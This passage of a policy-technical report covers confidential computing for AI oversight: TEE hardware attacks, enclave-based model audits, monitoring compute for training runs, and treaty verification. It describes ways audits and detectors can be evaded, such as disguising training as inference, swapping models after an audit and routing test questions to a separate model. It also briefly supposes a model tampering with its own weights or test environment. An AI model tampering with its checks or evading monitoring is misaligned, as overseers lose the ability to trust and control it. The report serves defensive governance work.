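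Researchers also found ways to forge AMD's attestation evidence with software alone. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on SEV-SNP that interferes with how AMD's security processor sets up memory protection. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change a confidential VM's memory or forge valid attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the secret seed from which an AMD EPYC Milan processor derives its attestation keys. AMD uses a different signing key for each firmware version so that customers can reject machines with outdated firmware. An attacker who has the seed can calculate the keys for newer versions and make a vulnerable machine pass as an updated one.

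Milan is an older generation, and vendors do treat software attacks as their responsibility. But a tenant who accepts that vendors exclude physical attacks still has to keep up with software attacks like these, because physical security doesn't stop them.

### Memory encryption with freshness

The most complete remedy would be to change the encryption so that each write uses a new counter value. Identical data would then no longer produce identical ciphertext, which would defeat TEE.fail. If the processor also checked that the counter was the latest one, it would reject the stale data that DDRop leaves behind.

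Intel's original SGX, on PC processors, varied the encryption with every write, but it protected at most 512 MB of memory. Intel dropped this variation on servers to raise the limit to 1 TB.

Checking memory against counters gets slower as the memory grows. Suppose the processor keeps a 7-byte counter for every 64-byte block of memory. The counters take up about 59 MB for 512 MB of memory and 120 GB for 1 TB, an overhead of 11% in both cases. Neither set fits inside the processor, so the counters have to sit in the same memory that the attacker can interfere with. The processor then needs further counters to protect those counters, and so on, until the top layer is small enough to keep on the chip. More memory means more layers, and a single read may have to check several of them.

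Cheaper measures stop only some of the attacks. The WireTap researchers suggested several, according to SecurityWeek, including mixing enough random data into each encrypted block and running the memory bus faster. Random data would make values harder to recognise, but it wouldn't reveal that a write never reached memory. Faster buses look less promising now that a $159 device can keep up with DDR5.

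No software update can add freshness to the servers already in use. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption engine through microcode, the updatable low-level code on its processors. AMD and Intel both released software fixes after KU Leuven's 2024 attack, BadRAM, but the university's later attack, Battering RAM, got around them, which suggests that partial fixes don't last.

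Intel announced in October 2026 that its upcoming Diamond Rapids processors would be the last to support SGX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. TDX attestation currently relies on an SGX program, so Intel will presumably have to build a new way to sign TDX reports. If the new design never puts the signing key in main memory, an attack like TEE.fail could not read it from there. Applications' own keys would still be exposed, and existing SGX servers will have support into the early 2030s.

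### Proving where a machine stands

An attacker can use a stolen attestation key anywhere, so a tenant needs to know that a report came from a machine in a guarded building. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes evidence that a confidential VM is running in a data centre, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse particular machines. A stricter version is a list of individual processors known to be in secure places. Attestation certificates identify the individual processor, so a key stolen from an unlisted server would be rejected. Chuang and colleagues say that several blockchain services are already adopting location checks or lists of this kind.

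A list is probably the best protection a customer can get on current hardware, but an interposer on a listed machine defeats it, as does a key taken from one. The customer's data must also reach the machine that produced the report. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden into attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption that websites use. The researchers tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection. None prevented an attack in which the customer checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

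Whether a list can be trusted also depends on who compiles it. A developer can reasonably accept one from its cloud provider. A regulator could accept the same list if the provider had no stake in the result. If a company runs its own servers, the regulator would have to inspect the machines and make its own list. It would also need some way to tell whether anyone had opened the machines after the inspection.

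### Seals and revocation

A tamper-evident case could provide that for a single server. The inspector would have to check the memory slots for an interposer before sealing the case, and treat any unsupervised opening as a compromise, because installing DDRop takes only minutes. Repairs would make this expensive, since each replacement of a failed memory module would need a witness and a new seal. There seems to be no published test of a sealed GPU server against an interposer.

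Chip makers do sell physical protection in other markets. In November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal embedded chips, which it says can withstand sophisticated physical attacks (TechPowerUp, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*). The announcement does not cover the EPYC processors that host confidential VMs.

A vendor can revoke a leaked key only after someone discovers the leak, which may never happen if the thief uses the key quietly. Revoking every key that TEE.fail could have exposed would cut off all the honest customers on three generations of Xeon. Revocation is even less useful against DDRop because the attacker never takes the key. To detect that attack, an inspector would have to open the server and find the board.

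## Auditing a model inside an enclave

Testing a private AI model usually forces one side to take a risk. If the auditor sends its questions to the developer's service, the developer can read them, and they may end up in the training data of its next model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. If the developer hands over the weights instead, the auditor might leak them. With a TEE, often called an enclave, the auditor can send its questions and the developer its weights to a machine that neither can look into, and only the result comes out.

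Hiding the computation helps the regulator in the earlier example here, because a developer whose weights stay secret has less reason to refuse a test. Three prototypes have tried auditing a model inside an enclave. The first was a 2024 pilot by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute) and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. A Cambridge group built the second, described in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025). Google announced the third, which used one of its commercial Gemini models, in August 2026.

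| Prototype | Model | Test | Machine | Speed and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 pilot | GPT-2 | Five rows of biology questions | H100 with AMD SEV-SNP, on Azure | 71 seconds to move the data and compute |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Four processor cores on AWS, no GPU | 1.84 tokens per second; $5.80 per 100,000 tokens |
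| Gemini pilot | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Unreleased prompts about harmful content | H100 with Intel TDX, on Google Cloud | Not published |

### How both sides approve the code

The 2024 pilot used public substitutes for confidential material. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, in place of its own models, and AISI supplied five rows of the CAMEL-bio dataset in place of its confidential tests. The model answered the questions inside the TEE, and only the researcher who had started the test received the output. The aim was to see whether two organisations could agree on a computation, so the answers mattered little.

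The 2024 and Gemini pilots both used PySyft, OpenMined's software for running code on data that belongs to someone else. The procedure was broadly this:

1. Each side can publish a mock version of its secret, with the same format but invented contents. The auditor writes the test code using the mock model.
2. One side rents a machine and starts PySyft in a TEE. That side can switch the machine off but gets no other special powers.
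3. The auditor submits the test code and the developer submits the code that runs the model. Each reads and approves what the other has submitted.
4. Each side gets a fresh attestation report and compares the measurements with the ones it expects.
5. Each side sends its secret through an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.
6. PySyft runs the approved code, sends the result to whoever the two sides have agreed on, and the machine shuts down.

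The hardware's report covers PySyft and the operating system, but not the test code, which arrives later. Both sides depend on PySyft to run only the tests they approved, so they need to trust its source code as well as the chip.

Letting each side read the other's code may expose secrets. In the 2024 pilot, AISI could see the model's whole design, which was harmless with GPT-2 but would not be with a commercial model. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting each side black out passages. The software checks that the hidden passages call only functions from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and none that could send data over the network. This check keeps the auditor's questions from leaking, but it doesn't show that the hidden code runs the model the way the public service does, because a developer could build almost any model from the approved functions.

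In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor shows its test code only to the regulator and sends it to the TEE encrypted. The code runs in a closed-off sandbox and can return only one combined result. A dishonest auditor could still hide a little information about the weights in that result. A score out of 500 carries at most nine bits, while the compressed Llama model has about 32 billion bits of weights.

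The audit score has to be signed together with hashes of the model and the test, or somebody could attach a different score to a valid report. The text of *Attestable Audits* describes a signature that covers all three, but the paper's pseudocode signs only the hashes and publishes the score separately. Anyone who builds the system should follow the text, not the pseudocode.

A signed score also doesn't show how many attempts came before it. A developer could test twenty versions of a model and publish only the best result. In the Cambridge design, the TEE publishes a first attestation before it receives any model, so a public log of those attestations would at least show how many tests had started.

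### A real model on its owner's machines

The Gemini pilot was the first of the three in which both sides had secrets to protect. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit auditor, used prompts that MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, had never shown to any model. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither auditor could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

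In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind describes this as cryptographic verification of both sides' privacy. The technical report is more cautious. It lists three weaknesses:

- Google could not rewrite all of Gemini's serving code with open-source parts in the time available, so AVERI could neither inspect all of it nor apply the approved-function check to all of it.
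- Outsiders can read the source of Google's operating system for the TEE, but they cannot rebuild it and get the same measurement, because each build includes private signing keys.
- Google's own services sign and check the attestation report.

AVERI knew about the first weakness and accepted it. But the three weaknesses matter more together than any one does alone, because Google also owned the model and the machine. AVERI was hiding its questions from Google, which ran the cloud, supplied code that nobody outside could fully read, and vouched for the result of the check. AVERI had much better protection against an accidental leak than an ordinary API would give it, but it still relied partly on Google's word for protection against a determined effort by Google to see the questions.

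PySyft allows the test to run on another company's cloud, which would have been fairer. Google would then have had to trust a competitor's data centre to protect Gemini's weights, including from the physical attacks described earlier. A regulator might get a developer to agree more easily by accepting the developer's own cloud but requiring an independent attestation service.

In August 2026, Google Cloud and MLCommons launched a service that tests medical models on patient data without exposing the models or the data (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*). The US standards agency, NIST, is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the findings in voluntary standards.

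### What an audit costs

*Attestable Audits* gives the only detailed prices. At the enclave's 1.84 tokens per second, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours. An ordinary L40S, a mid-range Nvidia GPU, did the same work in about eight minutes for 12 cents.

The paper reports that the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but its own prices give a ratio of 48 ($5.80 against $0.12). The 21.7 figure compares the GPU with an ordinary CPU without a TEE, at $2.61. Most of the cost difference between the prototype and the GPU comes from the lack of a GPU, since the group chose Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run only on CPUs. With four cores in both cases, the TEE reduced speed by only 10%, from 2.04 to 1.84 tokens per second. It roughly doubled the price because the group had to rent a larger machine and leave half its cores outside the TEE.

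Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as an ordinary test, which now looks too pessimistic. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) served a Llama model of the same size from one H100. Confidential computing reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 requests at a time and by 15% with one. An auditor can send questions in large batches, so the 2.9% figure is the better guide.

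Preparation and approval take more time than the computation. The 2024 pilot took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which data transfer and computation took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. Participants spent the rest preparing and approving a five-row test of a public model, with everyone on the same call. They asked for a simpler way to see that the result was sound, like the lock icon in a web browser. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues also wanted a shorter approval process, ways to schedule large tests over many GPUs, and research into what the timing of traffic between those GPUs might reveal. In 2026, the Gemini team still found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

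Auditing larger models is also a problem. Both GPU pilots used a single H100, but the largest models need many GPUs. The Gemini team plans to try clusters, where the networking limits described earlier will apply.

### Is the public using the audited model?

Even a perfect audit shows only how one set of weights behaved on one machine. The developer could load a well-behaved model for the audit and sell access to a different one. Neither PySyft pilot described a way for outsiders to rule this out.

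An auditor can't identify a model by its public name alone, because the provider can change the model without renaming it. In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o so that it flattered its users, then reversed the change within four days, all under the same name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tested whether a more precise label would help. Over two months they sent the same prompt 69,600 times across six OpenAI model names and recorded the "system fingerprint" that OpenAI returned with each answer. Even the most stable name, a dated version that was supposed to stay fixed, returned 37 different fingerprints. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the fingerprint covers, so the weights may never have changed, but an auditor couldn't use the fingerprint to confirm that.

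An auditor also cannot reliably tell which model a provider is running by asking the public service questions. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the writing of four models from that of compressed versions, and they were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A statistical test of the answers also failed when the provider used the compressed version for a fifth of requests. A dishonest provider could make detection harder still by recognising well-known test questions and sending only those to the real model. Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to each word works better, but the auditor needs a reference copy of the model and the provider must release the probabilities.

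The Cambridge design uses a hash of the weights instead. The public service also runs in a TEE, which fetches the signed audit result from a public log, hashes the model it has been given and stops if that hash differs from the audited one. Otherwise, it signs each answer together with the hash, the user's prompt and the audit score. A customer can check that signature without seeing the weights. Because the TEE would run the same measured code for everyone, the provider could not secretly send the auditor's questions to a different model.

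This closes the largest gap, provided the reports are not forged, but several smaller ones remain.

**A hash of the weights covers too little.** After an audit, a developer could remove the filter that blocked dangerous answers and leave the weights unchanged. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) therefore proposes a report that ties together the time and hashes of the weights, the rules applied while the model runs, the settings for choosing each word, and the serving code. Ristea and Mavroudis would add the hidden instructions that a provider puts before each conversation, and any search or other tools the model can use.

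Even a harmless update to the weights or any of the other parts changes the hash. A regulator that demanded an exact match would have to repeat the audit after every update or let the developer fall out of compliance. *CertClaim* (2026), a method for checking which model is behind a coding service, makes a list of authorised configurations part of the provider's claim. A regulator could similarly use a list of authorised hashes. It could also rerun the approved test on each new version, which would need little human time after the first approval.

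**The audited model may be an approximation.** The Cambridge design lets a developer test a compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed record that the compressed model was made from the full one. The record doesn't show that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the full model scored 58.9% on a general knowledge test and the compressed model 51.4%, partly because it gave more answers in the wrong format. The rates of toxic answers were closer, at 2.6% for the full model and 2.4% for the compressed one. For a safety audit, a regulator should insist on testing the version that customers will use, now that confidential GPUs make this possible.

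**Some copies of the model may run outside a TEE.** A regulator can pose as a customer and treat any answer without a valid signature as a breach. This check doesn't work for copies that the developer uses only internally, because customers can't query them.

Few customers can get signed answers of this kind yet. According to Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026), smaller companies including Phala, NEAR AI and Venice offer model services in TEEs, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing one. These services exist to keep users' prompts private, and their public records mainly cover code. To link a service to an audit, the operator would also have to publish a hash of the weights.

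If a developer won't use TEEs, spot checks are an alternative. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses cryptographic proofs to check a small share of a service's requests, which lowers throughput by less than 1%. It is designed to catch providers that save money by swapping in a cheaper model. If it checks one request in a thousand and always detects a swap in the requests it checks, a provider that swaps models on 10,000 requests is almost certain to be caught, but one that does so on ten chosen requests has a 99% chance of escaping. Identifying a model from its answers alone needs no help from the provider, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that the limits of this approach "need to be more rigorously understood".

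### What a fixed test leaves out

Experienced auditors often find the worst behaviour by following up on a strange answer, which they can't do if both sides approved every question in advance. Trask, Messing and colleagues note that evaluators also read or alter the model's internal activity for certain high-stakes tests, and that many get direct access to the weights to do it.

Auditors can still run a wide range of tests when their code must be approved in advance. The 2024 pilot put no limits on the code a researcher could propose. An approved program could choose each question based on the previous answer, or have a second model ask the questions. It could also examine the model's internal activity inside the TEE and release only a summary. But the auditor still has to think of each method beforehand and request approval again when the results suggest another one. At 28 minutes per approval,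 twenty rounds would take both sides more than nine hours. The developer could shorten this by approving a whole class of tests at once, with a limit on how much each test may release.

People can also question the model directly. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff read and judged the responses themselves, so the TEE released more than a score. The Cambridge design goes further by letting anyone send private prompts to the audited model once it is in service. An auditor could probe the model this way for weeks without the developer learning what the auditor was looking for. The developer takes on some risk, because a large number of answers can help someone copy parts of a model. But the developer already takes that risk with every paying customer, so it is a weak reason to refuse an auditor.

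The model's internal activity is a stronger reason. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, recording the main signal between layers produces about 260 kilobytes per token, compared with a few bytes for the token itself. A developer would reasonably want to keep that data in the TEE, but then the auditor can't browse it for anything unexpected. For that kind of work, a regulator will probably still need a few trusted people with direct access.

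A model being tested on what it can do with tools, such as breaking into a computer network, might tamper with its own weights or test environment. The Gemini team suggests that the hash would then stop matching and the machine would halt. This would require software inside the TEE that keeps checking during the test, because ordinary attestation would not catch a change made after launch. The auditor would also have to make sure that the model could not tamper with that software.

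## What a cloud provider can still see of a confidential workload

A cloud provider that rents out confidential GPUs still knows who the customer is, how many GPUs the customer rents, how much power those GPUs draw and how much data goes in and out. It can't see the code, the data or the detailed readings that normally show what a GPU is doing. The provider can use the bill alone to calculate an upper limit on the size of a computation, but not to tell whether the customer was training or serving a model. This isolation hinders verification, because one plan for regulating AI relied on cloud providers to notice and report large training runs.

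### From reporting training runs to screening customers

The first full version of that plan was *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). It proposed that providers protect developers' models, record who uses how much computing power, verify what the largest customers do, and cut off those that break the rules. Banks already do something similar when they identify customers and report suspicious payments.

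US Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. It also called for cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report any that trained at that scale, and the Commerce Department proposed rules for this in January 2024. But the government rescinded the order in January 2025, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026).

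US export rules have since focused on who the customer is. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule opened some chip exports to China to case-by-case review. One licence condition, published in the Federal Register, requires the company receiving the chips to screen its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users.

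A broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over a network was not subject to export controls. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not import. The new rule narrows that gap by requiring suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre that they know will give a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres must also investigate who owns and controls their customers. The bureau's summary of the changes includes no duty to report training runs.

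Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across linked data centres. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. At full speed on 16-bit numbers, those GPUs would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The new rule therefore applies to much smaller customers than the old order, but only if they come from the listed countries.

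One part of the rule does depend on what the customer computes. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. If a Chinese customer claimed this exemption, the data centre's operator would need some way to check the claim, but on a confidential machine the operator could not see what the customer was computing.

Nvidia's compliance programme, announced on 30 November 2026, does not fill this gap. Nvidia will require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the US to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites, and it says it is applying the new remote-access rules worldwide. A reliable count of chips would help a regulator who needs to know how many machines to ask about. But in the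 announcement, Nvidia does not mention checking what the chips compute, or say whether the tool works on a GPU whose driver runs inside a tenant's confidential VM.

### What confidential computing hides

Heim and colleagues used interviews and privacy policies to work out what providers already know about their customers. The table compares this with what providers can still see in CC mode.

| Information | Ordinary rented machine | Confidential machine |
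|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity and payments | Visible | Visible |
| GPUs rented, and for how long | Visible | Visible |
| Power draw | Visible | Visible on the provider's own meters |
| Network traffic | Amount, timing and destination | The same |
| GPU firmware | Visible | Visible through attestation |
| Image the virtual machine starts from | Visible | Visible, but other programs can arrive later, encrypted |
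| How busy the GPU's cores and memory are | Some providers collect this | Hidden |
| Code, data and model weights | Within reach, but providers promise not to look | Hidden |

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how Nvidia blocks the provider's usual ways of observing a GPU. CC mode turns off the GPU's performance counters, because an observer could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. It also disables JTAG, a connection that engineers use to debug a chip from outside. The server's management controller can still reach the GPU, but gets only anonymous information about the card's health. Their white paper doesn't list the health readings, so it is unclear whether the card still reports its power use.

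CC mode reduces the provider's visibility less than the table suggests. When a cloud assigns a whole GPU to a virtual machine, only the driver inside that machine controls the GPU, with or without CC mode. The tenant therefore already had the most convenient access to the GPU's readings, and CC mode mainly stops the provider from getting them through the management controller.

Providers also say they won't look at customers' code and data unless they have to keep the machines running or the law compels them. Confidential computing changes little in normal operation, but it removes those exceptions. In the process that Heim and colleagues propose, a large customer declares what it is running, the provider checks the declaration with an automatic classifier, and someone investigates if the result is unclear. On a confidential machine, the investigator would have nothing to examine unless the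 customer cooperated, and a provider under court order could hand over only ciphertext.

### An upper bound from the bill

The provider can still calculate the most computing that a customer could have done:

*operations ≤ GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second*

Suppose the developer in the earlier example rents 20,000 H100s for 90 days, or 43.2 million GPU-hours. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and twice as many on 8-bit numbers.

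| Assumption | Operations | Compared with 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers, full speed | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | Three times the threshold |
| 16-bit numbers, full speed | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | One and a half times |
| 16-bit numbers, 34% of full speed | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | About half |

The last row is the most realistic, since Heim and colleagues assume 34% utilisation for a large training run. (They estimate that reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes around 60,000 H100s, but about 38,000 would be enough at 34% utilisation.) Only the first row is a safe upper bound, because the provider can't see which number format the customer uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers. This also makes number format a poor way to distinguish training from inference.

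The bound can rule out small customers, because anyone who has used fewer than 14 million H100-hours cannot have reached 10²⁶ operations on that provider's machines. A developer could split a run between several providers, so Heim and colleagues recommend recording how fast a customer can compute as well as its total computation. The provider would then notice a customer renting enough GPUs to reach the threshold in a few months, even if that customer left before reaching it.

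A provider can't tell from the bound what a large customer's work is for. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and inference about two, because training adds a backward pass that takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. With a 70-billion-parameter model, 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations would be enough to train on 125 trillion tokens or to process about 370 trillion tokens for customers, and the bill would be the same.

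Network traffic gives the provider a clue about whether a workload is training or serving a model, since a model in service has to receive questions and send answers, while a training run exchanges little with the internet. But text takes up so little space that a developer could easily fake the traffic of a model in service. At four bytes per token, 370 trillion tokens come to 1.5 million gigabytes, or about 190 megabytes per second across 20,000 GPUs. No one seems to have published a test of how well a provider could classify AI workloads from encrypted traffic alone.

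### Telling training from inference by power

Power draw is more promising because it is harder to fake. Three studies from 2026 tried to detect training from electrical or similar readings, including when someone was trying to hide the training.

| Study | What it measured | Result without disguise | Result with the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The GPU's built-in telemetry | 98.2% accuracy | 43% accuracy |
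| Gargiulo and Kulp | One GPU's power cable | 97% accuracy | 48–88% of training detected; at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | A simulated data centre's power supply | At least 96% of training detected | 27% detected in five minutes; 87% in a day |

Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier to distinguish training from all other workloads, using nine readings that Nvidia GPUs provide once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. They also devised 20 families of disguises, such as slowing the GPU down or mixing training with inference. The classifier averaged 92% accuracy on disguises absent from its training data.

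This method needs almost no resources to run, but it is the one that a provider can no longer rely on under confidential computing. It assumes that nobody can tamper with the readings. In a confidential VM, the tenant controls the driver that supplies them, so the provider would be classifying the workload from readings that the tenant could falsify.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200, so they did not have to rely on the driver. They took five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Training stood out mainly because of the optimiser update, the step that changes the weights, which inference does not have. The GPU spends this step waiting for memory, so its power draw briefly dips.

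The four disguises tested cut training speed by 28–69%. The hardest to detect was to train only a small set of added weights and spend most of the time on decoy inference. A classifier trained on the other three disguises caught it 48–88% of the time, and a rule that looked for the dip raised the detection rate to at least 98%.

A cloud provider could use this method on a confidential GPU, though it might have to collect new examples first, because the idle gaps that CC mode adds to inference would change the power trace. All the recordings also came from one GPU, and fitting a probe to every GPU in a large data centre would be a major project.

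*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect large training runs using only a meter on the building's power supply that takes at least two readings per second. In a large training run, all the GPUs compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls at that rate. The rate drifts as chips heat up or network links slow down, which defeats a test for one fixed frequency. The paper therefore uses a method from sonar that finds the most likely path of a changing frequency over time.

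Of eight ways to hide training from this tracker, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step worked, concealing it in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the tracker still detected at least 87% of such runs, with false alarms on 0.1% of honest ones. The variation did not slow the GPUs, but the model learned less from each operation. In small experiments, it needed 93–267% more computation to reach the same quality. At that rate, a developer who had rented 20,000 GPUs would need roughly 39,000 to 73,000 to finish on time.

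These results are encouraging for a regulator, but they come from simulated power data. In the simulation, one workload took 90% of the power, whereas many tenants may share a commercial data centre. The provider could address this by metering each tenant's racks separately. Batteries or other equipment that smooths the power supply could also weaken the signal, and data centres have good reason to install it because large power swings cause problems for the electricity grid.

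Reinforcement learning may be harder to classify. The model generates many answers and then updates its weights according to how good they were, so it spends much of the time doing inference. This resembles the disguise that worked best against Gargiulo and Kulp's probe, although the developer would not be trying to hide anything. None of the three studies describes a test on reinforcement learning.

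False alarms also add up. A provider that checked 100 large inference customers every day for 90 days, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, would wrongly flag a customer about nine times. Nine false flags are manageable if each leads to a private question, but not if each leads straight to an accusation. Heim and colleagues warn that an error rate of 5%, which earlier classifiers achieved, may be too high for reports to a regulator.

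Power monitoring also threatens the developer's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered a model's design and weights from this kind of physical signal. Their own classifier worked almost as well after they cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, so a regulator could agree to use a slower probe. A building meter that takes a few readings per second should reveal much less.

### A reporting program inside the enclave

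The readings that CC mode hides from the provider are still available inside the confidential VM. Heim and colleagues suggest using enclaves to let a customer prove a fact about its workload to the provider or a regulator, much as in the audits described earlier. A program that reports training might work as follows:

1. The developer and the regulator agree on a small reporting program and build it into the virtual machine's image, along with the GPU driver.
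2. The developer starts the machine from this image, which allows no logins, and the regulator checks the attestation report.
3. The program reads the GPU's telemetry and classifies the workload.
4. Once a day, it signs a short statement, such as the number of GPU-hours spent on training, and sends it to the regulator.

The program could also monitor the weights, since training changes them and inference does not. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this as moderately feasible and less than three years away. The program would have to identify which parts of memory hold weights, because inference constantly changes other data, such as the KV cache. A developer might try to keep a second copy of the weights somewhere the program did not check.

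The image has to stay locked so that the tenant can't stop the program or feed it false readings. That would be acceptable for a service that runs the same software for weeks, but much harder to work with for researchers who change their training code several times a day.

The privacy objection is that the regulator's program would run inside the one environment meant to protect the developer from outsiders. A flaw in the program could expose the weights or users' conversations. A government might later demand more detailed reports, and the developer's customers couldn't easily tell what had changed. Publishing the program's source code and limiting each report to a few numbers would reduce these risks. As a further safeguard, the program could report only suspected violations, as Heim and colleagues propose for cloud providers.

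### Attestation sent to the regulator

A less intrusive option is to restrict what a machine can do instead of monitoring it. The developer could use an image that includes software for serving models but not for training them, and that blocks other programs from loading. Somebody would first have to make sure that the serving software could not itself be used for training. The regulator would then check each machine's attestation report against the approved image.

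The provider's billing records show how many GPUs the developer is renting, so they would help a regulator find machines that the developer left out. If the bill shows 20,000 GPUs and the regulator has reports from only 19,000 different ones, the developer has to explain the other 1,000. This check needs both the bill and the reports, but it doesn't require the provider to see inside the machines.

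This check fails if the provider helps the developer cheat. Heim and colleagues consider collusion a particular danger when the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners, as is common among leading AI companies. A dishonest provider could leave GPUs off the bill or use the physical attacks described earlier to forge the reports.

The arrangement also gives the regulator detailed information about the developer's business, because each report identifies a chip and the software on it. Over time, the regulator would learn how fast the developer is growing and when it updates its systems. Anyone who stole these records could look for machines running software with known flaws. The problem is worse across borders, where Heim and colleagues expect governments to be tempted to misuse such access. A developer might agree to report to its own government but refuse to send the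 same information to a rival state.

### Public logs of approved software

With a public log, the developer would not have to send each government separate evidence about its software. The developer would publish the measurement of every image it uses, as Apple does for Private Cloud Compute, and anyone could compare an attestation report with the log. The cloud provider could help enforce the rules. It loads the initial image, so it can calculate the measurement and refuse to start a large job if that measurement is not in the log. The image would again have to block other programs from loading.

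A log creates its own privacy problems. Competitors could see how often a developer releases new software, and attackers could tell when it was slow to fix a flaw. If the developer also had to publish source code so that outsiders could judge what the measurement meant, it might give away techniques that make its service cheaper to run. An independent reviewer could read the code in confidence, but everyone else would then have to trust the reviewer.

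If only approved software could enter the log, whoever approved it could decide which programs people may run on large computers. A small company or university with unusual code might wait months for a review that a large developer could get quickly. Limiting the requirement to customers with enough GPUs to train a frontier model would exempt most such companies and universities. Those large customers also change their training code most often, so a log would work better for their public services than for their research.

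## Verifying an AI agreement between rival states

Suppose two rival states agree to limit the training of large AI models, and each wants evidence that the other is complying. The inspected state controls the data centres, the companies that run them and perhaps the company that designs the chips. It can open any server, it has excellent laboratories, and it may gain a military advantage by cheating. The verifying state, as the outside verifier, gets its evidence from machines that its rival controls.

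Confidential computing serves a different purpose here than in a commercial cloud, because the operator and the model's owner are on the same side. The verifying state mainly wants attestation, while the inspected state wants to keep its models secret from the verifying state. Keeping the models secret becomes difficult only when someone has to check them.

### What trusted chips would have to show

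Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four tasks. The verifying state has to establish that:

- the declared work ran as declared;
- that work followed the rules;
- the known data centres did no other large-scale work;
- no large data centre is hidden.

A state that wants to cheat will look for the verification task its rival does worst, so the arrangement is only about as strong as its weakest part.

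Baker and colleagues describe six ways to carry out these tasks. One uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use separate devices, namely network taps and sensors such as power meters. The others rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews, and intelligence agencies.

The method that uses the chips themselves needs secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software, and a signing key that the inspected state cannot extract. Confidential computing would help but is not essential. The process would be roughly this:

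1. The inspected state loads a job together with a declaration. The declaration gives the type of job, such as training, and the places in memory that will hold the weights and data.
2. The approved system software checks the declaration against what the job does. It cannot assume that the cluster's output is the trained model, because a cheat could hide weights inside harmless-looking output.
3. The software tests the model against the agreed rules, or signs a log so that somebody can test it later.
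4. The chip signs a certificate for the job and adds one to a counter that nobody can turn back.

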